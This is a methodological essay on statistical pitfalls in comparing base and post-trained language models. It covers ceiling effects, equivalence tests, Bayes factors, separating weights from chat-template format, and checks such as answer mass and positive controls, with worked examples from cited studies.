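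Some models have no usable probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) could not get them from Claude 3.5 or from several reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Even when a company provides probabilities, they can vary between identical queries. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) obtained 90% and then 82% for the same score. By default, Qwen3 0.6B gave a probability of 99.97% to the marker that opens its reasoning, so Ansari had to turn reasoning off to measure anything. In such cases, the best option may be to sample many final answers, but that works badly when the model is nearly certain.

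### Nearly certain answers

Post-training often makes models much more certain. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, while the base model spread its probability more widely. Ansari's tuned Gemma 3 4B, asked for a random number up to 30, put essentially all its probability on 17. Models' stated estimates can also cluster at the top of the scale. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), every probability that Claude reported for male targets was 95% or higher, compared with half of those that people gave. A treatment that raises answers can have almost no measurable effect when they are already this high.

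The log-odds L of an answer and its probability p are related by p = 1/(1 + e^−L). Suppose a treatment adds 1 to the log-odds. An answer that starts at 50% (L = 0) rises to 73%. An answer that starts at 99.3% (L = 5) rises only to 99.8%. To detect such a shift from sampled choices with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

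independent samples. That is 66 in the first case and about 4,000 in the second. The same happens in reverse near 0%.

Now suppose that the base model starts at 50% and the tuned one at 99.3%, and that the treatment shifts the log-odds equally in both. With 100 samples per condition, the researcher would probably find an effect only in the base model, and might wrongly conclude that post-training had removed it. The log-odds would have shown that the effect was the same size in both models.

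A researcher who suspects that a ceiling explains a result can check by looking separately at items that start away from the ceiling. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that models judging work on a five-point scale gave lower scores when they could see an earlier score. To test whether this was only because the original scores were so high, it separately analysed tasks where they were not near the top. The average score on those tasks still fell by 0.23, so the ceiling alone did not explain the drop. The same check works for a null result. If an effect appears on items where the model starts out undecided, near-certainty was probably hiding it on the others.

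Log-odds can also mislead, in the opposite direction. If post-training only multiplies all of a model's log-odds by four, a treatment that moves the base model from 1 to 2 moves the tuned model from 4 to 8. The effect quadruples in log-odds but shrinks in probability, from 15 percentage points (73% to 88%) to less than 2 (98.2% to almost 100%). D, the difference between the base and tuned effects, therefore has opposite signs on the two scales.

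Both figures are correct. Probabilities show how much the treatment changes what users will see, while log-odds show whether it still affects the model at all. Researchers studying suppression should usually treat log-odds as the main measure and report probabilities alongside them. A claim that post-training weakened an effect is safest when it holds on both scales.

### From "not significant" to "no effect"

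Suppose the tuned model's effect is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.04. It is 1.25 standard errors from zero (p = 0.21), so it isn't significant. Patra and Jha (2026) stress in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that a non-significant result does not mean there is no effect.

How much a null result shows depends on the size of effect the experiment could have detected. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports, alongside each null result, the smallest effect that the test had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard error. In our example that is 0.11, so if an effect of 0.08 would matter, the experiment was too small to detect it reliably, whatever its p-value.

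An *equivalence test* can provide direct evidence that an effect is negligible. The researcher first chooses a bound m, where any effect between −m and +m is too small to matter, and then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data reject an effect of +m or more and an effect of −m or less. Both are rejected at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. Here the interval is 0.05 ± 1.645 × 0.04, or −0.016 to 0.116. The effect is therefore negligible with a bound of ±0.15, but the test is inconclusive with a bound of ±0.10.

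The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the bound, but few researchers state one. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance. A study without a bound can still report the tightest one that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In our example this is ±0.116. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* points out that such a figure only rules out larger effects, because nobody decided beforehand that effects inside it were negligible. When its own bound was very wide, it called the result inconclusive.

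Tight bounds are expensive. If the effects of individual items have a standard deviation of s, and the true average effect is zero, then an equivalence test with 80% power needs about

n = [(1.645 + 1.28) × s / m]²

items. With s = 0.5 and a bound of ±0.15, that is 95 items, and halving the bound quadruples the number. Singh's planning formula has 0.84 in place of 1.28. But when the true effect is zero, the estimate can stray past the bound on either side, and with 0.84 the power is only about 60%. His item counts should therefore be about 38% higher for the 80% he intends.

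### Setting the bound from the base model

In a matched comparison, the effect in the base model is a natural reference point for setting the bound. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses similar reasoning for a different problem. It treats models as equivalent if they differ by less than 5 percentage points, because the gap between its better and worse groups of models was 30 to 48 points. It also repeats the test with bounds of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see how much the result depends on the bound.

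If the base model's effect is 0.30, a researcher might call the tuned model's effect negligible when it is less than half as large, which gives the bound of ±0.15. The choice of half is arbitrary, and a claim that the effect has almost disappeared needs a smaller fraction. In either case, the researcher should fix the fraction before seeing the tuned model's results.

The base effect is an estimate too, though. If its standard error is 0.05, its 90% interval starts at 0.22, and half of that is 0.11. The tuned model's interval reaches 0.116, so it would fail a test that used 0.11 as the bound. It is better to test directly whether the tuned effect is smaller than half the base effect. The difference is 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10, and if the two estimates are independent, its standard error is √(0.04² + 0.025²) = 0.047. That is 2.1 standard errors below zero, so the claim holds (one-sided p = 0.02).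 The matching test, that the tuned effect is above minus half the base effect, passes easily.

The Llama 2 70B pair in the survey study shows how this can change a conclusion. The base model's effect is 5.1, half of which is about 2.6. The chat model's effect is −0.5, with a 90% interval from roughly −3.0 to 2.0. This interval excludes 2.6 but includes −2.6, so we can rule out that the chat model kept half of the base effect, but not that it has a reversed effect of that size. The result is better evidence of a change in behaviour than of a null.

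An equivalence bound can also be too wide to support the claim. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested for equivalence within 5 percentage points, and acknowledges that this was the size of the effect the test was meant to rule out. A bound set at the base model's full effect would have the same flaw, because a tuned model that kept nine-tenths of the effect could pass.

### Bayes factors

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For an effect of exactly zero against some other effect, it depends on which other effects the researcher considers plausible. If these follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and the estimate is z standard errors (each of size s) from zero, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is

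BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²)]

Setting τ to 0.30, the size of the base effect, gives a Bayes factor of 3.5 for the example above. The data are then three and a half times as probable if the effect is zero as they are under the alternative. With τ = 0.10, which assumes that any surviving effect is probably small, the Bayes factor is only 1.4, which is almost no evidence either way. So the data are moderate evidence against a large surviving effect but little evidence against a small one.

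Patra and Jha distinguish a claim that an effect is negligible from a claim that it is exactly zero. Showing that the effect is negligible is usually enough when the question is whether it is absent or suppressed. Post-training adjusts millions of parameters, and there's little reason to expect it to leave an effect of exactly zero. An equivalence test also requires the researcher to state how small an effect counts as negligible, whereas a Bayes factor can leave this implicit in the choice of τ.

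### Four em dashes

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had the Llama 3.1 8B base model and its tuned version each write ten essays of about 1,000 words to see how often they used em dashes. The base model used four in 8,186 words, and the tuned model used none in 9,241. Freeburg concludes that the base model had a small tendency to use em dashes and that Meta's post-training reduced that tendency to zero.

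The first half is safe, since the base model did write some em dashes. The second half is much less certain. If both models used em dashes at the same rate, the chance that all four would fall in the base model's text is (8,186/17,427)⁴, or about 5%. That figure assumes that only a decrease would count. Freeburg argues that post-training raises the rate in some model families and lowers it in others, so an increase would also have been interesting. The chance that all four would fall in the same model's text, counting either model, is 13%. Both calculations treat the dashes as independent, but writers often use them in pairs around an aside, so the four dashes could come from two asides in a single essay.

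The tuned model's observed rate was zero, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.32 per 1,000 words. The base model's observed rate was 0.49 per 1,000 words, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.25. This is a floor effect, because the base model's rate is so low that even complete removal of the behaviour is hard to detect. About 16,000 words from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting complete removal.

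Freeburg's main experiment provides some of the missing text, since the tuned model wrote roughly another 20,000 words there without an em dash. Adding them lowers the chance that all four em dashes would fall in the base model's text to about 0.2%. However, half of those essays came with an instruction to avoid formatting, and there are no base-model essays from the same conditions. The added essays make a real difference more likely, but more essays from the base model would have been better evidence.

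### What counts as one observation

All these calculations need a standard error, and it is easy to get one that is far too small. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports effect sizes above 30 standard deviations, whereas psychologists usually call 0.8 large. These values come from three almost identical runs of the same models, and the paper includes a warning not to take them at face value.

*GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction for repeated answers to one question. If n answers have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as n/[1 + ρ(n − 1)] independent answers. With ρ = 0.5, 50 answers carry about as much information as two independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their replies as one unit. For one of its measurements, treating each reply as independent would have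 inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

For one pair of models, it helps to separate the two sources of noise. Let s_item be how much the true effect varies between items, and s_sample how much a single measured difference varies around its item's true effect. With n items and k samples of each, the standard error is

SE = √(s_item²/n + s_sample²/(nk))

With 50 items, s_item = 0.3 and s_sample = 0.7, the standard error is 0.108 with one sample per item, 0.053 with ten and 0.043 with a thousand. No number of samples per item can bring it below 0.042. Computing exact probabilities gives this minimum directly, and only more items can reduce it further. Prompt wording is another source of variation, which a study with a single wording cannot measure.

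None of this shows how other models would behave, because all the answers come from one network with one training history, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out. For a claim about post-training in general, each matched pair of base and tuned models counts as one observation. In all 15 of Ansari's pairs, the tuned model chose numbers less evenly than the base model. If the pairs were independent, the probability of such agreement by chance would be 0.00006, but Ansari warns that this overstates the evidence because several pairs share a developer and so are not fully independent. With only five independent developers, all in agreement, the probability would be 0.06. Training the same model again with a different random seed can also change the result.

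In Ren and Wang's priming study, D varied widely between pairs, from 1.40 to 9.46 across the seven tested. Thousands of extra trials on any one pair would have given a very precise estimate for that pair but still a poor guess about the rest. Based on the spread between pairs, the 95% prediction interval for D in an eighth pair runs from about −3.5 to 12, so the next pair could still show no change.

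## Separating the model from the prompt format

Ren and Wang's priming study could not separate the effects of post-training and the chat template, and the same problem arises whenever a study prompts base and tuned models in their usual formats. If a tuned model lacks an effect that its base model has, the cause may be the changes that post-training made to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or the template may have changed how strongly a model with the same weights responds to the treatment.

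### Two fair comparisons

Giving both models the same text shows what post-training did to the weights, because nothing else differs. Trott and colleagues did this in their main false-belief experiment. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also consider it the fairer method in *LLM DNA*. They summarised how 305 models responded to 600 prompts and trained a classifier to detect from the summaries which models were related. Removing the chat template from the tuned models' prompts raised the classifier's accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, which is weak support because accuracy varied by about 5 points between repetitions of the test.

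Giving each model its usual format instead measures how the assistant people use differs from the base model it came from. A researcher who wants to know what users will see needs this comparison, because a plain-text result could mislead them.

Using the same prompt format for both models gives one of them unusual input, because tuned models normally receive a template and base models normally receive plain text.

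### Crossing model with format

Running both models in both formats gives four conditions, which lets us separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt format. In this invented example, the effect is how far a unanimous group moves a model's log-odds towards the group's answer. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.10.

| Model | Format | Effect | What the cell shows |
|---|---|---|---|
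| Base | Plain | 0.80 | Whether the model had the tendency after pretraining |
| Base | Chat | 0.70 | Whether the template changes the behaviour without any post-training |
| Tuned | Plain | 0.65 | Whether the tuned model still shows the tendency without the template |
| Tuned | Chat | 0.05 | What users of the assistant would see |

The effect of the weights is the difference between the two models in the same format:

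Plain: 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15

Chat: 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65

The effect of the format is the difference between the two formats in the same model:

Base: 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10

Tuned: 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of the weights, 0.15 − 0.65 = −0.50. The difference between the two effects of the format is also −0.50. If the interaction were zero, post-training would have the same effect in both formats.

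A researcher who tested each model only in its usual format would compare 0.80 with 0.05 and find a D of 0.75, as if post-training had removed almost the whole effect. But the tuned model's null result appears only with the template. In plain text, D is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.14, which is compatible with no change.

Changing the weights in plain text adds 0.15, and then adding the template to the tuned model adds 0.60, for a total D of 0.75. In the other order, the template adds 0.10 and the weights add 0.65. When weights and format interact, the weights' share depends on the order, so no single percentage is correct. Averaging the two orders gives 0.40 for the weights and 0.35 for the format, but the four separate effects are more informative.

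The interaction combines four estimates. If they are independent, its standard error here is 0.20, twice that of a single cell, and the interaction of −0.50 is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.01). All four cells should use the same items so that the researcher can compute the interaction for each item and take the standard error of those values, as with D.

The tuned model in plain format is the most useful cell for telling erasure from suppression. If the effect appears there, post-training did not erase the tendency, and the better explanation is that the chat template triggers its suppression. But plain text may also lead the tuned model to continue a story about people who conform rather than answer as an assistant. In that case, the result would show that the model can still produce the behaviour, but not that the assistant leans towards the group and overrides that tendency.

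If the tuned model showed no effect in plain text either, the template would not explain its absence, and the tendency could have been erased or suppressed in some other way. If the effect vanished under the template in both models, the template alone could explain the null result, but the researcher would first have to check that the base model was still doing the task under the template.

### Predicting people's choices in games

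Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, ran all four cells with 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families. They tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value each round. In persuasion, a seller who might or might not know a product's quality tried to sell it to a buyer over 20 rounds. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchanged price offers. The fourth kind was ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. The people were playing against language models, though nobody had told them so for certain.

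Each prompt contained the rules and history of the game, followed by the start of a structured answer that lacked only the decision. Shapira and colleagues computed the probability of a decision such as "accept" relative to the alternatives, and correlated it with people's choices. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison for that pair of models and kind of game. They left out comparisons in which either model had an average answer mass below 80%, or in which neither correlation reached 0.3. Of 480 possible comparisons, 235 remained in the main analysis.

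| Base model's format | Tuned model's format | Base wins for each tuned win | Share won by base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Chat | 9.7 | 91% |
| Plain | Plain | 5.0 | 83% |
| Chat | Chat | 5.3 | 84% |

Base models won most comparisons when both models received the same prompt format, with or without the template. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the weights, not the format. This convincingly explains why base models came out ahead, but the format probably accounts for some of the size of their lead. The lead shrank when the template was removed from the tuned models' prompts or added to the base models' prompts, which suggests that the template made both kinds of model somewhat worse at predicting people. But the answer-mass filter can admit different model pairs in different formats, so the three ratios may not cover exactly the same models.

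The filters also raise the headline ratio, which is 9.7 to 1 (213 wins to 22) with them and 3.8 to 1 (380 to 100) without any filter. The ratio should drop somewhat without the filters, because they exclude many comparisons in which neither model predicts people well and the winner is largely a matter of chance. The published p-values, such as p < 10⁻⁴⁰ for the main result, assume that all comparisons are independent, although 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models.

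Estimating the interaction between model and format requires the average correlation for each combination of the two, because win counts don't show how large the differences are. The gaps could be very large, at least in the usual formats. In bargaining, the Llama 3.1 8B base model's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions, compared with −0.03 for the tuned model's. Someone who tested only the tuned model would have found no relation between its predictions and human behaviour.

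The advantage reversed in simpler settings. On 2,416 games that people played only once, tuned models won 57 comparisons to base models' 14 and were ahead in all 12 types of game. They also won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, with no opponent. In the longer games, tuned models won more often in the first round, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games, respectively.

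Shapira and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which they say pushes models towards how people ought to behave. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The tuned models' predictions correlated with it more strongly than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28). In games with several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and build reputations, which the equilibrium of a single round does not account for.

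The reversal is also evidence against a simple format explanation. If the template merely garbled the tuned models' answers, it should have hurt them in the first round too. A template could still do more harm in later rounds, because their prompts are longer, but base models also clearly outperformed tuned models when neither had a template.

It is less clear whether the tuned models still have the knowledge they appear to lack. Shapira and colleagues argue that they do, because a general loss of ability would have made them worse at everything. But doing well on one-shot games shows only that a model still understands games, not that it can predict retaliation. Unlike in the invented example, removing the template did not bring the tuned models level with the base models. Post-training may therefore have erased some of this ability, or suppressed it in a way that does not depend on the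 template.

### When the template changes the answer

The format matters much more for how models describe themselves. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight base models and their tuned versions on ten questions that invite self-description, with each question repeated ten times. The tuned models answered both with and without their chat templates. Another language model classified the answers by whether they contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", and whether they claimed some experience, such as "I feel".

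| Kind of answer | Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims an experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The choice of prompt format reverses the direction of the difference between base and tuned models. In the usual formats, claims of experience fall from 5.5% in the base models to 1% in the tuned ones, as if post-training had nearly eliminated them. In plain format, they rise from 5.5% to 15%. In all eight tuned models, adding the template raised the rate of disclaimers and lowered the rate of claimed experiences.

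The same arithmetic applies here, although these are rates of a kind of answer rather than effects of a treatment. For disclaimers, the weights add 24 points in plain format and the template adds another 17 to the tuned models, for a total gap of 41 points. This calculation needs only three cells. Maczan did not run the fourth, base models with a template, so the interaction between weights and template is unknown. A base model might also start disclaiming if the template's markers resembled chatbot conversations in its pretraining text.

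Claims of experience in plain format may not be about the model itself. Plain format lacks the markers that assign the model the assistant's turn, so a tuned model may be writing as a character. When asked what it feels like to be itself, the tuned Gemma 2 9B wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me", which reads like the start of a poem. Such an answer shows that post-training did not remove this way of writing, but it is weak evidence of what the assistant would report.

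The format made much less difference in the false-belief study, where the tuned models' accuracy rose only slightly with their own templates. But when Trott and colleagues added the template, they also replaced the unfinished last sentence with a question, so one change could have raised accuracy while the other lowered it.

Their chat version also supplied the beginning of the answer, "David thinks the wine is in the", and left the model to add the location, so the words just before the scored word were the same in both formats. This may explain why the template mattered so little. Maczan's models, by contrast, wrote their whole answers. A template's effect in one experiment therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in another, even for the same models.

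### When a model cannot use the format

Sometimes one of the four cells is unusable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied the vocabulary that small models use when asked questions such as what fascinates them. When they put these questions to the Qwen3 1.7B base model inside a chat template, it produced "token-level gibberish". They attribute this to the template's special markers, which the base model could not process. A base model may have seen such markers rarely or never in pretraining, in which case it has no useful way to represent them.

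Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore gave the base model plain questions and the tuned model templated ones. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the tuned model's answers and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. They acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template. They could have separated the two by also giving the tuned model plain questions, as Maczan did, which would not have required the base model to handle a template.

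If a base model fails in this way, its near-zero effect should not go into the interaction as a real measurement. The researcher can report the other three cells and leave the fourth blank. A cell may still be usable when the model fails in free text, because assigning probabilities to two permitted answers is easier than writing a coherent paragraph. The researcher can check whether each cell is usable by measuring its answer mass, the total probability the model gives to the permitted answers.

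Tuned models can also fail in their own templates. In the persuasion games, Shapira and colleagues found that all 11 tuned Gemma models had an average answer mass of 25% or less in their usual format, and most were close to zero. The corresponding base models had at least 70%, so the filter excluded all 11 pairs from those games.

Base models can also fail in plain text if the wording is wrong. Shapira and colleagues tried 14 wordings of their prompts, and four left too few usable comparisons. Three of these replaced the structured opening of the answer with ordinary text. When the prompt ended in "Answer: " or "I", the base models' answer mass dropped from about 90% to below 10%. "The decision is:" did slightly better, but not well enough. The fourth wording removed the dialogue between the players. A researcher who used one of these wordings without checking the answer mass could have mistaken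 a base model's failure to answer for the absence of a tendency.

### Smaller mismatches

Two prompts with the same question can still differ in their *system prompt*, a block of instructions before the user's first message. The difference is easy to miss because some templates insert a system prompt by default. Qwen 2.5's template, for example, adds a sentence describing the model as a helpful assistant unless the researcher supplies other text. If the plain version lacks this sentence, the comparison of formats also tests the effect of calling the model helpful. The researcher can either remove the sentence from the template or add it to the plain version. Gemma 2's template has no place for a system prompt, so instructions have to go into the user's message, and it is safest to put them there for every model.

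Role labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" provide a useful format between plain text and the full chat template. They present the text as a conversation without special markers, and pretraining data contains similar transcripts. If an effect disappears when the labels are added, the conversational setting is enough to remove it. If it disappears only in the full template, the markers or the default system prompt are more likely to be responsible. This comparison is especially helpful for effects that depend on conversation, such as sycophancy. A base model may also write the user's next message, so the researcher should cut its answer off at the next label.

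An *answer cue* is the text just before the answer, such as "Answer:". A *prefilled answer* supplies the first words of the reply. Both models should receive the same cue or prefilled answer, and in the chat version it should come after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If it is in the user's message, the tuned model may treat it as something the user wrote and start a new reply.

Prefilling makes the two formats more alike and raises the answer mass, but it can also remove some of the behaviour the researcher wants to study. A tuned model that would normally refuse has no chance to do so once its reply begins "I choose option". If the effect appears only with a prefilled answer, the model's usual opening may have been hiding it. Researchers need a separate run without prefilling to see what users would get.

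Spacing matters because most tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "garage" at the start of a line and " garage" in the middle of a sentence are different tokens. In the plain false-belief passage, the answer follows a space. In a chat template without a prefilled answer, it usually comes first on a new line. A program that counts only one of these tokens may find almost no answer mass in one format, even when the model gives the answer nearly all the probability. Adding the probabilities of both tokens and their capitalised versions avoids this.

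A space at the end of the prompt causes a similar problem. After "Answer:", a model normally produces the space and the next word as a single token. If the prompt already contains the space, the model has to use a less familiar token without one. This may have contributed to the failure of "Answer: " in the games study, but it can't be the whole explanation, because "The decision is:" has no final space and also failed. The structured format that worked ended in an opening quotation mark, which normally has no space after it.

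Software can also add differences. Many tokenisers automatically put a start-of-text marker before any input, so the tuned model receives the marker twice if the researcher has already applied a template that contains it. Printing the exact tokens for one item in each of the four cells takes a few minutes and reveals most of these problems.

### Several wordings in every cell

Even when formats match, a result can depend on how the prompt is worded. In the games study, wording made little difference. Ten wordings produced enough data to compare, including versions that described the player as selfish, fair-minded, emotional or an expert in behavioural economics. Each model kept its usual format throughout. Across bargaining and negotiation, base models won between 92% and 98% of comparisons with each wording, and 959 of 1,003 in total.

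The prompt's wording hardly changed which models won, but it had more influence on which models could be included. With the standard prompt, 106 comparisons passed the filters, compared with only 62 when the prompt mentioned "accept" and "reject" in the opposite order. A study with a handful of pairs could have lost most of its data through this change.

Other effects may be far more sensitive to wording. Suppose a researcher tests one matched pair in plain format with five wordings, and the differences between the base and tuned effects are 1.1, 0.6, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.5. The average is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.2 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 1.17. A researcher who used only the first wording might have concluded that post-training greatly weakened the effect, and one who used only the fourth that it changed nothing. Testing more items with either wording alone would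 have made the estimate more precise without revealing that the result depends on the wording.

Five wordings per cell are a reasonable minimum, and more are better if the results differ between them. Each wording should appear in all four cells, so that the researcher can compute the interaction for each wording. The wordings should differ only in ways that should not affect the result, such as the phrasing of the instructions, the order of the options and the answer cue. A change in the treatment, such as a larger group or a more plausible wrong answer, belongs in a separate experiment.

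The researcher should choose the wordings and set the minimum answer mass before seeing any effects. If a wording falls below this minimum in any cell, the researcher should drop it from all four, because otherwise the cells would contain different prompts and the effect of format would again be mixed up with the effect of wording. If a base model falls below the minimum with every wording under the template, this rule would leave no data, so the researcher should instead leave that cell blank and compare the other three.

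## Checking that the base model is doing the task

A base model can assign nearly all its probability to the permitted answers without answering the question. Chan and colleagues object to testing base models' reasoning because of this possibility. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of any text, whether the text is right or wrong, so they argue that neither its errors nor its successes count as a participant's answers. If they are right, an effect in a base model may not be the bias a researcher was looking for, and a null result may only mean that the model was not doing the task.

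### The instruction-following objection

Chan and colleagues compare a base model to a classifier trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. If someone tested the classifier on guessing patients' gender and it did worse with older patients, this would not show that such classifiers are biased about gender, because nobody trained them to predict it. Similarly, pretraining does not select for correct answers, so a base model's wrong answer need not be a failed attempt at a right one. This holds even when the prompt tells the model to answer correctly, because a text containing that instruction can still continue with a wrong answer.

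Chan and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving 13 base models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) 7,600 pairs of short arguments to finish. In one pair, the valid argument is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the conclusion "Sam made dinner" follows. The invalid one has the same first sentence but continues "Sam made dinner. Therefore,". "Ann had lunch" does not follow, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann had not had lunch.

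A simple word pattern produces both conclusions. The model picks the name that has appeared only once and copies the words that came after it. Earlier research had found components in language models that do each step. Most of the 13 models completed most valid and most invalid arguments this way. Gemma 3 1B was the clearest exception, often departing from the pattern on invalid arguments. But when Chan and colleagues read the outputs of the exceptions, they found near-copies with a wrong tense or mixed-up words, such as "Ann had dinner", and no sign that the models had detected the fallacy.

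This is good evidence that a correct conclusion from a base model doesn't show logical reasoning, but weaker evidence that validity makes no difference to these models. The experiment recorded only the most likely continuation, so a model that gave the pattern a probability of 99% after valid arguments and 55% after invalid ones could have scored the same on both. Chan and colleagues also didn't test tuned models, which might have completed the invalid arguments the same way.

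### Which claims need an attempt at an answer

The objection matters less when the effect is defined as a shift in the probability of some text. If a unanimous group makes its answer more likely to come next, that is a fact about the model whether or not it is trying to name the right line. A claim that the model made an error of judgement is different, because an error requires an attempt to get the answer right. The same experiment can often support either kind of claim:

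| Experiment | Claim about text | Claim about judgement |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | "Garage" becomes more likely if David was away | The model works out what David believes |
| Conformity | The group's answer becomes more likely | The model gives up an answer it had judged to be right |
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number in the prompt | The number distorts the model's estimate |
| Invalid arguments | The model repeats the other half of the "if" sentence | The model commits a fallacy |

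Studies of word choice, grammar, repetition priming and random numbers mostly make claims of the first kind. The games study by Shapira and colleagues does too, since it measured only how well a model's probabilities matched people's decisions. Studies of logical fallacies, base-rate neglect, overconfidence and mathematical ability usually make claims of the second kind, and a base model's answers need much more support for those claims.

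A claim about text still requires the right control, since a base model might move towards an anchor simply because it tends to repeat numbers it has just seen. If the control prompt contains the same number somewhere irrelevant, such as in an invoice reference, copying should raise the number's probability in both versions of the prompt. For either kind of claim, a null result requires evidence that the model was doing the task.

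Chan and colleagues answer several objections to their view. One is that developers often mix instructions and worked answers into pretraining data, which blurs the line between base and tuned models. Chan and colleagues accept this, but reply that developers do not deliberately exclude faulty reasoning from pretraining data, whereas they choose only successful responses for post-training. Another objection is that certain techniques can make a base model follow instructions without further training. They think these techniques might control for the problem, but leave it to the researcher to show that they worked. A third objection is that base models' scores help predict how good their tuned versions will be. They reply that the scores cannot separate how much of the later improvement comes from better reasoning and how much from better instruction following.

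They recommend that researchers focus on tuned models when studying reasoning. That isn't possible in a matched comparison, which needs the base model too. They also warn that findings about base models may not carry over to tuned ones, but this is not a problem here because the comparison measures whether an effect carries over.

Post-training does not guarantee that a model will do the task either. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gave small language models instructions that conflicted with the usual aim of a familiar task, such as answering multiple-choice questions or classifying the sentiment of a text. Some models gave the standard correct answer anyway. A tuned model can therefore look competent while ignoring the sentence that contains the treatment, so researchers should run the same checks on both models.

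### How much answer mass is enough

Answer mass is the simplest check. If L is the set of permitted answers and x is the prompt, it is

A(x) = Σ P(ℓ | x), summed over all answers ℓ in L

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, use "validity rate" for the total probability that a model assigns to the permitted answers. They recommend rewording a prompt until the rate is close to 1, and only then testing the hypothesis. Since the rate doesn't depend on which permitted answer the model prefers, a researcher can improve the prompt without looking at the result.

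How close to 1 it needs to be depends on the measure. For the most likely answer, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, derive an exact condition. In their example, someone wants to submerge themselves in water, and the model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is on other words. Even if all of those were synonyms for "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still win. In general, the leftover probability cannot change the choice if

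1 − A(x) < P(first choice) − P(second choice)

Log-odds need a stricter standard. Here the log-odds of "whirlpool bath" against "puddle" are 0.45, but they would be 0.20 if all the leftover words meant "puddle" and 0.62 if they all meant "whirlpool bath". A treatment that shifted the log-odds by 0.2 could therefore have changed only which synonym the model chose. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.38, an answer mass of 0.98, the range is only 0.41 to 0.49.

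A practical rule is to require an average answer mass of at least 80% in each of the treatment and control versions. The games study used this 80% cut-off. A study that relies on small shifts in log-odds should aim for 95% or more. Both figures are conventions, so it also helps to report how far the leftover probability could move the estimated effect.

High answer mass shows that a model has picked up the answer format, but it doesn't show that the model is doing the task. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the answer options in the prompt, the mass on those options rose substantially, but the accuracy of some base models, such as OPT 30B, fell sharply. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a small model on one example from each of many tasks and tested it on new ones. The share of its answers in the right format rose from 27% to 97%. Its accuracy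 rose from about 13% to 43%, roughly the same as the 42.6% scored by guessing at random among the permitted answers.

### Checks that the model has read the question

A *positive control* is a test that the model should pass if it is doing the task at all. For an Asch-style experiment, it could be the line-matching question without the group, with the same answer options and prompt format. A second control could have the experimenter announce the right answer, to confirm that information in the transcript can change the model's response. The model must not be able to pass a control by using a shortcut, such as always naming the last location mentioned in a false-belief passage.

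The control should also be no more demanding than the experiment. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 7B on analogies. The model improved earlier in training when it had to choose between given answers than when it had to produce one. If the main experiment compares the probabilities of two answers, a base model that fails a free-text control may still be able to do the experiment's task.

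*Comprehension items* test whether the model's predictions reflect the facts on which the treatment depends. For example, the researcher could continue the story about David and Marta in plain prose with "When Marta moved the wine, David was" and compare the probabilities of "away" and "there". These items belong in separate runs, since asking about David's absence just before the main question would draw attention to it. A null result from a base model that fails these items is not meaningful, because the model may not have distinguished treatment from control.

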